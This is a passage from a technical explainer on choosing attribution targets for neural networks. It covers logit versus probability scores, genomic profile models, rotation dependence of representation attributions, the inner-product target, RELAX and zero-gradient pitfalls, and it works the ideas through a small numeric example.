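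*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that Grad-CAM methods did better on probabilities, integration-based methods did better on logits, and plain gradient methods fluctuated between the two. Lerma and Lucas advise the opposite for both the Grad-CAM and integration families. Their advice rests on a mathematical argument and one set of images, so the benchmark is stronger empirical evidence. However, it measures how well a map finds a trigger planted in the model, and a target that is good at this may still be poor at separating two breeds of dog. Wang and Wang themselves conclude that logits locate objects better and probabilities bring out the contrast between classes. In language models too, the choice between these scores can change which words rank highest, as the section on generated text describes.

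The choice of score depends on the question. The logit suits a user who wants to see where the model detects anything dog-like, provided nobody has tampered with the model. A difference or the log-odds suits a user who wants to know why the model predicted one class over the alternatives. The probability works best with path and removal methods, whose attributions can be read as percentage points.

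### Adding outputs together

All the targets so far centre on one class. Crabbé and van der Schaar suggest a target that covers every class at once by weighting each output's attribution by the probability of its class. When one class dominates, the result is close to the ordinary attribution for that class, and when several are likely, each contributes. With a linear method, this takes a single run on

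g(x̃) = Σₖ pₖ(x) × fₖ(x̃),

where x is the original input, x̃ is any altered version of it, fₖ is output k, and the weights pₖ(x) stay fixed.

With the example's logits as the outputs, weighting (2, 0, 1) by 0.731 and (−1, 2, 1) by 0.269 and adding them gives (1.193, 0.538, 1.000). Feature 3, which scored zero for the difference, now scores almost as high as feature 1. The weighted sum shows which features support the likely classes as a group. Subtracting its attributions from the logit's, (2, 0, 1), gives (0.807, −0.538, 0), which is the log-probability's gradient times the input.

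The weighted sum also has the shift problem, because its weights add up to 1. Adding five times feature 2 to both logits raises that feature's score from 0.538 to 10.538.

Crabbé and van der Schaar's own version uses probabilities as both the outputs and the weights, which removes the shift but creates another problem. In the example, it gives (0.273, −0.182, 0), a scaled-down copy of the scores for the probability of class 1. If both classes had a probability of 50%, the target would be half of p₁ plus half of p₂, which is always 0.5, so every feature would score zero. The target therefore fails when two classes are balanced, although it was meant to help with balanced classes. Separate attributions for the leading classes are more informative in that case.

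### Regions in image segmentation

A segmentation model classifies every pixel of an image, so it outputs a score for each class at each pixel. Explaining a single pixel's score is rarely useful. A doctor who asks why the model marked a tumour is asking about the whole marked region, so the natural target is the sum of the "tumour" scores over that region.

Suppose the example's outputs, 3 and 2, are the "tumour" logits at two neighbouring pixels. As before, their sum of 5 gets the scores (1, 2, 2). The region being summed over has to stay fixed while the method alters the input. If the region consists of all pixels with a score above 1.5, setting feature 1 to zero changes the logits to 1 and 3 and removes the first pixel from the region. With the original region, the sum falls from 5 to 4 and feature 1 scores 1. With the region recomputed, the sum falls to 3 and feature 1 scores 2, partly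 because the sum no longer includes the first pixel.

The sum grows with the size of the region, so an average is better for comparing a large tumour with a small one. If the image contains two tumours, summing over only one excludes the evidence for the other. The shift problem applies at every pixel, but subtracting the "background" logit before summing removes it.

### Profiles along a genome

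Genomic models produce outputs of a similar shape. *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax* (Avsec, Weilert and colleagues, 2021) introduced BPNet, a network that reads 1,000 letters of DNA and predicts where four transcription factors (proteins that bind to DNA and regulate genes) attach to it. For each protein, BPNet predicts the total amount of binding and a profile of how that total is spread over 1,000 positions on each of the two DNA strands. The profile alone has 2,000 numbers, but a biologist wants one score per letter that covers the whole profile.

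Avsec and colleagues take the logit at each position, multiply it by the predicted probability of binding there, and add up the results over positions and strands:

target = Σᵢ,ₛ pᵢₛ(x) × zᵢₛ(x̃),

where i is the position and s is the strand. Positions with strong predicted binding count most. This has the same form as Crabbé and van der Schaar's sum, with positions in place of classes, and it appeared a year before they wrote that they knew of no earlier use of their approach. The attribution method is DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activity on the input with its activity on a reference input. Linearity reduces 2,000 runs per protein to one.

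The code uses a "stop gradient" instruction to hold the probabilities constant. Without it, the gradient times input scores in the three-feature example change from (1.193, 0.538, 1.000) to (1.783, 0.145, 1.000). The published pseudo-code also averages over the two strands, whereas the formula adds them. Averaging halves every score, which doesn't affect the ranking but matters when comparing the size of scores from two implementations.

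The target also has the shift problem. A stretch of DNA that raises the logits at all positions equally doesn't change the predicted profile, but it still gets credit. Subtracting the average logit over the positions before weighting removes that credit.

Avsec and colleagues used these scores to locate 241,005 binding motifs, short DNA patterns that the proteins recognise. Their method found more motifs with a matching footprint in the experimental data than two standard tools, MEME and HOMER, though that result reflects the model and the motif search as well as the target. The *JASPAR 2026* database has since used BPNet models and DeepLIFT to derive motifs for 240 transcription factors.

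The predicted total is a single number, so it needs no weighting, and explaining it can highlight different patterns in a sequence than explaining the profile does. *ChromBPNet* compares the two targets for a BPNet model of DNA accessibility, trained on data from an experiment that cuts DNA with an enzyme. High scores for the total highlighted the motifs of known transcription factors. High scores for the profile also highlighted sequences the enzyme prefers to cut, and these were somewhat more common than the real motifs. The enzyme affects where the cuts fall, so the profile scores describe the model correctly, but the total would be a better target for a biologist looking for regulatory DNA. *Interpreting regulatory mechanisms of Hippo signaling through a deep learning sequence model* computes both sets of scores and searches for motifs in the regions that contributed most to the total.

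## When the output is a representation: explaining one coordinate at a time

In the genome example, a biologist could add up 2,000 outputs because each one had a known meaning, but the coordinates of an encoder's output usually have none. An autoencoder, for example, consists of two networks, an encoder that compresses each input into a short vector and a decoder that rebuilds the input from that vector. After training, developers often drop the decoder and use the encoder's vectors for other tasks. A contrastive encoder for photographs is trained to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same photograph and dissimilar representations to different photographs. Neither kind of training specifies what any coordinate should stand for.

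Plots made with t-SNE and UMAP are also representations. Both methods plot data with many features, such as the activity of thousands of genes in each cell, so that points close together in the data tend to stay close on the page. The two axes of the plot are its coordinates. In *Explaining t-SNE Embeddings Locally by Adapting LIME*, Bibal, Vu and colleagues describe these axes as hard or even impossible to interpret.

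A user can still run any attribution method on a single coordinate, but another coordinate system might have served the encoder just as well.

### A rotation changes every coordinate

Let us again treat the outputs 3 and 2 of the three-feature example as coordinates, h₁ and h₂. We can rotate the axes by about 53 degrees by replacing these coordinates with

h₁′ = 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂

h₂′ = −0.8h₁ + 0.6h₂.

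The rotation changes the representation (3, 2) to (3.4, −1.2). For a second input, (0, 2, 1), it changes the representation from (1, 3) to (3, 1). Before and after the rotation, the distance between the two representations is √5 and their inner product is 9. A program that searches or clusters by distance or inner product therefore gives the same results with either version of the representations.

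The attributions do change. Gradient times input is linear in the target, so the scores for the first new coordinate are 0.6 × (2, 0, 1) + 0.8 × (−1, 2, 1) = (0.4, 1.6, 1.4). Features 1 and 2 swap ranks, so feature 2 now scores highest and feature 1 lowest. If we rotate the axes by about 63 degrees instead, the first coordinate's scores become (0, 1.79, 1.34), and feature 1 seems to have no effect.

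Training often gives no reason to prefer a representation over a rotated version of it. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) notes that t-SNE embeddings are invariant under rotations and shifts, but not under scaling, and *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) advises readers to treat rotated t-SNE plots as equivalent. Shifts don't affect attributions, because gradients and Integrated Gradients depend only on how a coordinate changes. Contrastive losses usually compare representations through inner products, which rotations preserve.

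In an autoencoder, the decoder can undo a rotation of the representation. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes a small network that multiplies its input by a matrix W to get the representation, then multiplies the representation by the transpose Wᵀ to rebuild the input. Replacing W with OW, where O is a rotation, changes the representation's coordinates but leaves WᵀW unchanged, so each input still produces the same output as before.

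One remedy is to choose the rotation deliberately. *Finding the Most Interpretable MDS Rotation for Sparse Linear Models based on External Features* (Bibal, Marion and Frénay, 2018) does this for multidimensional scaling (MDS), which places points on a plot so that the distances between them match the data. Because MDS preserves only distances, the weights linking its axes to other features are arbitrary, and the paper's method searches for the rotation that makes these weights easiest to interpret. If the plot came from people's ratings of how similar foods are, the features might be sugar and fat content. *BIR* (Marion, Bibal and Frénay) develops this into a method called Best Interpretable Rotation, and *BIOT* extends it to embeddings with more dimensions. The chosen axes can be useful, but they depend on which outside features the user supplies.

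### Pooling the maps of all coordinates

Another remedy is to explain every coordinate and combine the maps, since embeddings typically have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, too many to inspect one by one. In *Explaining, Evaluating and Enhancing Neural Networks' Learned Representations*, Bertolini, Clevert and Montanari (2022) treat each coordinate as a separate output, compute a map for each, and pool the maps by taking the mean, the mean absolute value or the variance at each pixel. When they explain the embedding in terms of a hidden layer, they also pool over that layer's channels.

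The table applies these rules to the example before and after the 53-degree rotation. It uses the sum of absolute values instead of their mean, which only doubles the scores here, and also includes the root of the sum of squares.

| Rule | Original axes | Rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate only | (2, 0, 1) | (0.4, 1.6, 1.4) |
| Second coordinate only | (−1, 2, 1) | (−2.2, 1.2, −0.2) |
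| Mean | (0.5, 1, 1) | (−0.9, 1.4, 0.6) |
| Sum of absolute values | (3, 2, 2) | (2.6, 2.8, 1.6) |
| Variance | (4.5, 2, 0) | (3.38, 0.08, 1.28) |
| Root of the sum of squares | (2.24, 2, 1.41) | (2.24, 2, 1.41) |

Only the last rule, the root of the sum of squares, gives the same scores on both sets of axes. Each feature's scores on the two coordinates form an arrow, and this rule computes the arrow's length. Feature 1 has the arrow (2, −1), feature 2 has (0, 2) and feature 3 has (1, 1), which add up to the representation (3, 2). A rotation turns all the arrows by the same angle without changing their lengths.

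This rule discards the direction of each arrow. The lengths add up to 5.65, but the representation has length 3.61, so completeness is lost. Two features with long arrows pointing in opposite directions would both get high scores, even though their effects on the representation cancel out. The rule also needs a separate attribution for every coordinate, because squaring breaks linearity in the target. The inner-product target, covered in the next section, needs only one run and keeps the signs.

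The sum of absolute values is less stable, but with d coordinates it stays between the arrow's length and √d times that length, whatever the rotation. In two dimensions, a rotation can therefore swap the ranks of two features only if their arrows differ in length by a factor of less than 1.41. Features 1 and 2 can swap because their ratio is 1.12, but feature 3 cannot overtake feature 1 because their ratio is 1.58. For an embedding with 512 coordinates, the factor is about 22.6, so the limit rules out very few swaps.

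Bertolini and colleagues suggest pooling channels by absolute value and coordinates by variance, or the other way round, to find the features that dominate a representation. They suggest using absolute values at both steps to find features that the embedding does not capture. The second method still finds these features if the embedding is rotated, because a feature with zero effect on every coordinate also has zero effect on the rotated ones. Variance is riskier because it can be zero for a feature that affects every coordinate, such as feature 3 in the example, which adds one unit to both.

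Positive and negative scores cancel in the mean, as Bertolini and colleagues acknowledge. They prefer variance partly because it gives sparser maps, with fewer bright pixels, than absolute values do. They prove that the variance at each pixel is no larger than the mean when all the scores lie between 0 and 1. This makes the map fainter, but not necessarily sparser once it is rescaled for display. Their example images are better evidence of sparser maps than the proof is.

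To test whether pooled maps reflect what a network has learned, they compared the map for a real image with the map for random noise and called the average difference the noise score. They then randomised the weights of one layer at a time in the image classifier ResNet18. The more accurate versions tended to have higher noise scores, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The maps therefore depend on the trained weights, which is a minimum requirement, but the test doesn't show that the highlighted pixels determine the representation.

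### What a sum of coordinates misses

Zaqy and Bent (2026), in *Attribution Through the Decoder*, compare pooling with a single summed target in networks that predict a direction or a 3D rotation. These networks output raw coordinates, and a fixed formula turns them into the prediction. For example, a network that estimates where a person is looking may output three numbers, which the formula scales to a vector of length 1. Explanations commonly target the sum of the raw coordinates. Zaqy and Bent instead follow each feature's effect through the formula, in every direction the prediction can move. For gaze, they rank pixels by the length of the resulting vector, as in the last row of the table above.

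Some of this movement doesn't change the sum. If a two-dimensional output has a fixed length and equal coordinates, a small turn raises one coordinate by as much as it lowers the other, so the sum stays the same. Zaqy and Bent prove that for any fixed, smooth target, the outputs of a given length include at least two points where a small turn doesn't change the target.

They then set the highest-ranked pixels to zero and measured how far the prediction moved. On gaze images, removing the top 10% of pixels moved the prediction by 4.52 degrees with the map for the sum and by 6.50 degrees with the pooled map. For a network that predicts the orientation of objects with six raw coordinates, the average change over nine removal levels was 48.9 degrees with the map for the sum and 63.0 degrees with the pooled map. A single target that ignored irrelevant changes in the raw coordinates reached only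 49.2 degrees, so the advantage came from keeping all the directions.

The test suits the pooled maps because it counts movement in any direction. The advantage also depends on the heat-map method. When Zaqy and Bent tested a different orientation network using LayerCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM that weights each location separately, the plain sum did better than the basic pooled map at low removal levels. They detected no difference between the sum under LayerCAM and a pooled version of LayerCAM. That version separates positive and negative gradients before combining them, so it depends partly on the axes. Rotating the axes by 30 degrees changed its map by about 11% of the map's range.

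### Explaining a t-SNE plot

Attribution on a t-SNE plot faces another obstacle because t-SNE returns positions only for the data it receives, not a function that gives the position of an altered data point. In *MEDALLION*, Jung, He and colleagues (2026) supply that function by training a neural encoder to reproduce the plot. Training minimises the average of ‖f̂(xᵢ) − zᵢ‖², the squared distance between the encoder's output for data point xᵢ and that point's original position zᵢ. They then run a method such as Integrated Gradients on each axis and add up each feature's absolute scores across the axes. The encoder can also place new data points, and the same method can explain their positions.

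A second version, MEDAL, adds a decoder to rebuild the original data from the plot. The decoder's errors show which points the plot represents poorly, but the explanation still comes from the encoder alone.

Their first test used a t-SNE plot of 64-pixel images of handwritten digits. Since nobody knows the correct attributions for such a plot, they compared the scores with how much each pixel mattered to two digit classifiers, a neural network and a random forest (a collection of decision trees). The table gives the average correlations over individual images.

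| Method for explaining the plot | Neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder only | 0.377 | 0.355 |
| Encoder with decoder (MEDAL) | 0.342 | 0.291 |
| BIR | −0.010 | 0.114 |
| LIMEADE | −0.016 | 0.040 |

BIR and LIMEADE approximate the plot around each point with simpler models. For BIR, Jung and colleagues cite the paper by Bibal, Vu and colleagues on adapting LIME to t-SNE. They also tried a method that differentiates t-SNE directly, but it took 14 hours and returned scores close to zero everywhere.

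The encoder's scores agree with the classifiers' much better than the alternatives do, but a correlation below 0.4 is modest. The comparison with the neural network also favours the encoder, because Jung and colleagues used Integrated Gradients on both. The random forest column is more convincing because it doesn't share a method with the encoder. But a classifier relies on pixels that separate the digits, while t-SNE doesn't use the labels and may also arrange images by slant or thickness.

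Jung and colleagues also applied the method to single-cell data, where each feature is a gene's activity. In a plot of immune cells from a cancer study, with 6,912 genes, the ten highest-scoring genes for B cells included CD79B and MS4A1, which biologists use to identify B cells. The list for natural killer cells included the known markers NKG7 and GNLY, although these cells had no distinct region in the plot. On 23,800 cells from the mouse brain, the method found known markers for several cell types but no consistent ones for astrocytes. MEDAL's decoder rebuilt astrocytes poorly, so they advise caution with that cell type.

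These results suggest that the scores can recover real biology, but known markers are an easy test because they differ strongly between cell types. Jung and colleagues note that the encoder explains the finished plot, not the t-SNE algorithm. They add that an encoder can match every position while relying on different features from the original method. They also warn against reading the scores as causes or using them in place of a careful analysis of which genes differ between groups of cells.

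The scores also depend on how the t-SNE plot is rotated, a limit that follows from their definition and that Jung and colleagues do not report. A rotated plot is equally valid, and rotating the encoder's output fits it with the same error. But the rotation mixes the Integrated Gradients scores on the two axes, as in the worked example, so the sums of their absolute values can change. With two axes, the factor of 1.41 applies to the scores for any single cell. A marker gene far ahead of the rest would stay on top, but closely ranked genes could change order for no biological reason. Using the root of the sum of squares would prevent this without extra attribution runs, because the method already computes the scores for both axes. It would not remove the differences between separate t-SNE runs, which can produce plots that are not just rotations of each other.

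### When the axes do matter

Some networks treat their coordinate axes differently from other directions. A ReLU does this because it acts on each coordinate separately. It leaves (3, 2) unchanged but turns the rotated version, (3.4, −1.2), into (3.4, 0). Rotating that back gives (2.04, 2.72) instead of the original (3, 2).

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) show in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* that a linear change made before a ReLU can be reversed after it only if it reorders the coordinates, multiplies them by positive numbers, or does both. A network with a ReLU after the representation therefore can't compensate for an arbitrary rotation by adjusting its next layer.

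This could explain an earlier result. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) counts how many units in a layer respond to a recognisable concept, such as a colour, texture or object. Rotating the layer preserved its ability to distinguish images but significantly reduced the number of interpretable units. Godfrey and colleagues repeated the test on ResNet-50 and saw the same drop. Rotation didn't reduce the count in a version they trained without the final ReLU, and it increased the count in ConvNeXt, which also has no ReLU at that point. Both networks without the ReLU had far fewer interpretable units on any set of axes, so removing it didn't make all directions easy to interpret.

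*Soft Matching Distance* (2023) reports that the coordinates of separately trained networks line up better than chance would predict, which is evidence that the axes are not completely arbitrary. But *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) finds that although the choice of axes matters, more than one set can give the same accuracy. A user should therefore check how the encoder ends. A ReLU at the output is a reason to look at individual coordinates. If the representation comes from a plain linear layer and other programs use only its distances or inner products, there is little reason to expect its axes to be special.

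A ReLU network also allows one coordinate to be doubled and the weights applied to it halved, which leaves the network's final output unchanged but changes the root of the sum of squares. If we double the second coordinate in the example, the pooled scores change from (2.24, 2, 1.41) to (2.83, 4, 2.24), and feature 2 replaces feature 1 as the highest-scoring feature. Godfrey and colleagues mention that weight decay limits this freedom during training. When users compare representations by distance, the scale carries information, because doubling a coordinate would change the distances.

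Even when the axes are special, the user has to find out what they mean. A later section covers probes and sparse dictionaries, which are methods for finding meaningful directions that don't have to align with the axes.

### Autoencoders with coordinates meant to be meaningful

Disentangled autoencoders are designed so that each coordinate follows one property of the data, such as the position or size of a shape. They usually build on the variational autoencoder (VAE), whose encoder returns a mean and a spread for each coordinate. An extra training term, weighted by β, encourages the coordinates to vary independently. If this works, a map for one coordinate should explain one property, and pooling would mix properties the model had separated.

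Crabbé and van der Schaar tested whether such maps reveal what each coordinate does. They trained 120 VAEs with three coordinates on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 120 with six coordinates on dSprites, a set of simple shapes. Each group contained two kinds of disentangled VAE at three values of β, with 20 models per combination. For every coordinate, they computed a map of the input pixels with Gradient SHAP, a gradient-based estimate of SHAP values, and measured how strongly the maps of different coordinates correlated.

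If stronger disentanglement made coordinates rely on different pixels, their maps would become less correlated as β rose. On MNIST, the similarity of the maps fell only slightly (its rank correlation with β was −0.15), and on dSprites it rose (0.43).

For each dataset, Crabbé and van der Schaar also looked at the model whose maps were least similar to one another, which should have been the easiest to interpret. Some coordinates responded to one image but not to a similar one. One coordinate's map highlighted the inside of a square in one image and the edges of the square in another, and the maps for several coordinates often highlighted the same region.

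They explain the overlap by pointing out that separate properties can depend on the same pixels. A shape's position and size, for example, both show up at its edges. If a bar on a line has its left edge at a and its right edge at b, its centre is (a + b)/2 and its width is b − a. The slopes with respect to the two edges are (½, ½) for the centre and (−1, 1) for the width. The two properties can vary independently, but a map of absolute values would look the same for both after rescaling. The signs distinguish them, because moving both edges to the right by the same distance shifts the centre but doesn't change the width.

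The experiment is therefore good evidence against identifying a coordinate's meaning from its map alone. It is weaker evidence about whether the coordinates have meaning, since the similarity of the maps doesn't measure this, and β sets only how strongly training encourages disentanglement, not how much the model achieves. Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that combining the maps loses no interpretable information specific to each coordinate. That is too strong when the user already knows what a coordinate means, perhaps from changing it and watching what the decoder draws. If the third coordinate reliably tracks size, its map shows which pixels the encoder uses to encode size, which a pooled map cannot show.

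## Explaining the representation as a whole

A map for one coordinate depends on an arbitrary choice of axes, and pooling the maps of all coordinates takes many attribution runs and often loses the signs. Another option is to compute a single number from the whole representation and explain that number. Two methods do this by comparing the representation of the original input with that of an altered copy. Crabbé and van der Schaar use the inner product of the two representations, and *RELAX* (Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues, 2021) uses the cosine of the angle between them.

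### The inner-product target

The method of Crabbé and van der Schaar has three steps:

1. Run the encoder f on the input x and store the representation f(x) as a fixed vector.
2. Define the target function g(x̃) = ⟨f(x), f(x̃)⟩. The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results.
3. Run an ordinary attribution method on g at the input x.

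This is a sum of the coordinates, each weighted by its value at the original input. In the three-feature example, the stored representation is (3, 2), so g(x̃) = 3f₁(x̃) + 2f₂(x̃). Gradient times input gives the scores 3 × (2, 0, 1) + 2 × (−1, 2, 1) = (4, 4, 5).

In code, a short wrapper around the encoder computes g, and a library such as Captum treats the wrapper as a model with one output. The stored vector has to stay fixed, because if the wrapper recomputes both vectors in the inner product for every altered input, the target becomes the squared length of the representation, and the occlusion scores change from (4, 4, 5) to (3, 4, 8).

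The target has two properties that are easy to prove, the first of which is a form of completeness. Since g(x) = ⟨f(x), f(x)⟩ = ‖f(x)‖², the scores from a complete method add up to the squared length of the representation minus a baseline value. In the example the baseline value is zero, so 4 + 4 + 5 = 3² + 2² = 13. Few users think in squared lengths, though, and doubling every coordinate of f(x) quadruples every score. Dividing the scores by the length of f(x) gives (1.11, 1.11, 1.39), which add up to the length, 3.61, and are easier to compare between inputs.

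Second, rotating the representation doesn't change its scores. A rotation or reflection T preserves inner products, so ⟨Tf(x), Tf(x̃)⟩ = ⟨f(x), f(x̃)⟩ for every x̃. The target function therefore doesn't change, and neither do its attributions. The 53-degree rotation from the previous section turns the stored vector into (3.4, −1.2) and the scores for the two coordinates into (0.4, 1.6, 1.4) and (−2.2, 1.2, −0.2). Weighting these scores by the vector's coordinates and adding them gives (1.36, 5.44, 4.76) + (2.64, −1.44, 0.24) = (4, 4, 5), as before.

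Crabbé and van der Schaar define their scores only for attribution methods that are linear in the target, but neither proof uses linearity. Linearity only ensures that the result equals the weighted sum of the maps for the separate coordinates.

In the previous section, each feature had an arrow showing how it moves the representation: (2, −1), (0, 2) and (1, 1). The new score is the inner product of a feature's arrow with the representation, so a feature scores highly when it moves the representation in the direction it points. Feature 3 has the shortest arrow, so it ranked last by the root of the sum of squares. Here it ranks first because its arrow points in almost the same direction as the representation, (3, 2). A feature with the arrow (−2, 3) would score zero, even though removing it would move the representation by 3.61 units.

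### The choice of weights

Crabbé and van der Schaar justify the weights by treating each coordinate as the activation of a neuron. An inactive ReLU neuron outputs zero, so it adds nothing to the sum, and a strongly active one gets more weight. This argument applies to only some encoders. Their own encoder for handwritten digits ends in four linear units, whose outputs can be negative and for which zero has no special meaning.

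Even with a ReLU, a weight of zero can hide an effect. Suppose the example has a ReLU on both coordinates and the input is (3, 2, 1), which gives the representation (7, 0). Setting feature 1 to zero changes the representation to (1, 3). The inner product falls from 49 to 7, entirely because of the first coordinate. The second coordinate rises from 0 to 3, but its weight is zero, so the attribution gives feature 1 no credit for keeping it off. A classifier's attribution can similarly miss the importance of an absent concept.

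A better argument for the same weights uses rotations and reflections. Suppose the target is a weighted sum of coordinates, the weights depend only on f(x), and rotating or reflecting the representation must not change the scores. The weights must then rotate or reflect with the representation. Flipping every direction perpendicular to f(x) leaves f(x) unchanged, so it must also leave the weights unchanged, which is possible only if they point along f(x). The inner product with f(x) is therefore the only target that meets these conditions, apart from its scale.

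However, the argument depends on the position of zero being meaningful. Adding the same vector to every representation changes the inner product but not distances or single-coordinate attributions. If we subtract 3 from the first coordinate in the example, the representation becomes (0, 2) and the scores become (−2, 4, 2). On a t-SNE plot, the position of zero is arbitrary, so the inner-product scores would be too.

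One remedy is to use f(x) − f(x′) as the weights, where x′ is the baseline input. Any added constant then cancels, and the scores in the example return to (4, 4, 5). With Integrated Gradients, the scores add up to the squared distance between the representations of the input and the baseline.

### RELAX

RELAX adapts RISE, the random-mask method from the first section, to representations. It hides random parts of an image, runs the encoder on each masked copy, and computes the cosine similarity

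s(h, h̄) = ⟨h, h̄⟩ / (‖h‖ ‖h̄‖),

where h is the representation of the original image and h̄ that of the masked copy. The division removes the effect of length, so only the directions of the two vectors matter. Wickstrøm and colleagues chose this measure partly because many encoders learn without labels by using cosine similarity in their training loss. The score for each pixel is then an average over the masks, as in RISE.

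In the three-feature example, the average similarity over all masks that keep a given feature is 0.830 for feature 1, 0.834 for feature 2 and 0.900 for feature 3. Feature 3 scores highest because it alone gives nearly the original direction, with a similarity of 0.98. But hiding only feature 3 still leaves a similarity of 0.99, because the other two features together point almost the same way. A high RELAX score therefore doesn't mean that removing the feature would change the representation's direction much.

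RELAX also reports an uncertainty for each pixel, which is the variance of the similarity over the masks that keep that pixel. In the example, the standard deviations are 0.20, 0.18 and 0.09. The uncertainty measures how much the similarity depends on which other features are visible, and it doesn't shrink as the number of masks grows. A variant, U-RELAX, sets a pixel's score to zero when its uncertainty is above a threshold, such as the median for the image. On a photograph of two birds, this removed the bird in the background from the map.

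Using a limited number of masks also introduces error. Wickstrøm and colleagues prove that N masks keep a pixel's error below t with probability 1 − δ if N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2t²). They use 3,000 masks and state that this keeps the error below 0.01 with probability 0.99. At that probability, their formula gives a bound of about 0.03 for 3,000 masks and requires about 26,500 masks to reach 0.01. The errors they measured were far below the bound, so 3,000 masks may be enough in practice, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

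They tested RELAX on three ResNet-50 encoders, one trained on labelled images and two trained without labels, using SimCLR and SwAV. On photographs from the PASCAL VOC dataset, RELAX's highest-scoring pixel fell on a labelled object in 72.6%, 68.7% and 67.8% of cases, compared with 67.1%, 60.1% and 60.0% for the best gradient method. The gradient methods averaged the signed gradients of all coordinates, which has the weaknesses described in the previous section. The comparison therefore shows that RELAX beats a weak alternative, and it doesn't include the inner-product target, which appeared a year later.

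The tests also provide little evidence about whether the maps are faithful to the encoder. Finding labelled objects is a sign of a good map only if the encoder relies on those objects. A separate faithfulness test used the predictions of AlexNet, a different network. In a user study, 13 people looked at six maps for each of ten images and picked the one that best matched their own view of the important content. RELAX got 79 of the 130 votes, but these votes measure how plausible the maps look.

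RELAX needs only the encoder's outputs, so it also works on systems that aren't neural networks. Wickstrøm and colleagues applied it to histograms of oriented gradients, an older method that describes an image by the directions of its edges. For a photograph of a cat on a staircase, much of the emphasis in that method's map fell on a cord running along the stairs, while the maps for SimCLR and SwAV focused on the cat.

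### When the gradient is zero

Taking the gradient of the cosine similarity would be much cheaper than running thousands of masks, but it gives every feature a score of zero. Cosine similarity can't exceed 1, and it equals 1 when the altered input is the original input. A smooth function has zero slope at its maximum. If J is the Jacobian of the encoder at x and h = f(x), the gradient is

Jᵀ(h/‖h‖² − h/‖h‖²) = 0.

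The first term comes from the inner product and the second from the length in the denominator, and they cancel exactly.

The gradient is also zero for any smooth measure that reaches its maximum or minimum at the input being explained. For example, the gradient of the squared distance ‖f(x) − f(x̃)‖² is −2J(x̃)ᵀ(f(x) − f(x̃)), which is zero at x̃ = x. For a classifier, a user might try the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σₖ pₖ(x) log(pₖ(x)/pₖ(x̃)), which measures how far the new prediction is from the old one. Its gradient at x̃ = x is −Σₖ ∇pₖ(x), which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. The same is true of a language model's next-word probabilities, which matters for the targets in the section on generated text.

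The table compares three targets on the example, with zero as the baseline and as the replacement for hidden features. The squared distance has a minus sign so that higher values mean greater similarity.

| Target | Gradient times input | Integrated Gradients | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner product | (4, 4, 5) | (4, 4, 5) | (4, 4, 5) |
| Minus squared distance | (0, 0, 0) | (4, 4, 5) | (5, 4, 2) |
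| Cosine similarity | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0.211, 0.168, 0.008) |

Masking avoids the problem because it makes large changes to the input, which lower the similarity. Integrated Gradients usually avoids it too, because most of the path lies away from the maximum. The zeros in the last row are an exception because the example has no bias terms. Moving from the zero baseline to the input therefore scales the representation without changing its direction, so the cosine similarity is 1 along the whole path. ReLU networks without biases behave the same way, so explaining cosine similarity in them requires a baseline whose representation points in another direction. Averaging signed gradients over noisy copies of the input helps little, because copies on opposite sides of the maximum have opposite gradients.

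The inner product avoids the zero gradient because it has no maximum at x. A longer vector in the same direction would give a higher value. The inner product's gradient is Jᵀh, which is half the gradient of the representation's squared length. A plain gradient therefore shows which features would lengthen the representation, but not which would change its direction. A search program that ranks images by cosine similarity ignores length, so for that program the gradient explains only a property that doesn't affect the rankings.

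Many encoders also scale their outputs to length 1. The inner product then equals cosine similarity, and its gradient is zero for every feature. Crabbé and van der Schaar include plain gradients among their methods but don't have this problem with SimCLR, because they explain the layer before the projection head, the extra network whose output SimCLR uses to compute similarities.

Zaqy and Bent (2026) prove that a version of this limitation applies to any fixed, smooth target. The inner product is a severe case because, at the original representation, it misses small turns in every direction. Users who care about direction should therefore combine the inner product with a path or masking method, or pool the coordinates' maps as Zaqy and Bent do.

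### Masking the highest-scoring features

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested their scores by replacing the highest-scoring features and measuring how far the representation moved, a distance they call the latent shift. The table gives the three set-ups.

| Data | Encoder | Coordinates | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST handwritten digits | Denoising autoencoder | 4 | Black pixels |
| ECG5000 heartbeats | Recurrent autoencoder, trained on 2,919 normal heartbeats and tested on abnormal ones | 64 | Average normal heartbeat |
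| CIFAR-10 photographs | ResNet-18 trained with SimCLR | 512 | Blurred copy of the image |

In all three cases, replacing the first few features shifted the representation sharply, and replacing later ones added less. Replacing random features shifted it less overall. Integrated Gradients produced the largest shifts. For MNIST, removing the highest-scoring pixels from the dataset and training a new autoencoder raised the test loss more than removing random pixels did.

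This is good evidence that the scores are better than chance, but the latent shift measures something different from the target. It includes movement in every direction, while the inner product changes only with movement along the original representation. A method could therefore explain the inner product perfectly and still score worse than another method on this test. In the example, feature 3 has the highest score, 5, but masking it moves the representation by only 1.41 units, while masking feature 1, which scores 4, moves it by 2.24.

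Two teams repeated the experiments in 2023 using the original code. Pariza, Pal and colleagues (2023), in *[Re] Reproducibility Study of “Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models”*, and Langezaal, Belleman and colleagues (2023), in *[Re] Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, confirmed the results on MNIST and ECG5000. Neither team fully reproduced the CIFAR-10 results. Pariza and colleagues did not find the advantage over random masking. Langezaal and colleagues got curves of a different shape, although Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP still beat random masking. Crabbé and van der Schaar suggested to both teams that differences in the SimCLR model's weights could be responsible. If so, the advantage depends on the training run, and one contrastive encoder on small photographs is weak evidence for contrastive encoders in general.

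Pariza and colleagues also tested the method on other data. It worked on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64-pixel photographs in 200 categories, but on Cora, a graph of 2,708 academic papers and the citations between them, its scores did no better than random masking. They attribute this to gradients, which handle the all-or-nothing links of a graph poorly. The expected pattern also disappeared on MNIST when they replaced the black baseline with values that depended on the image.

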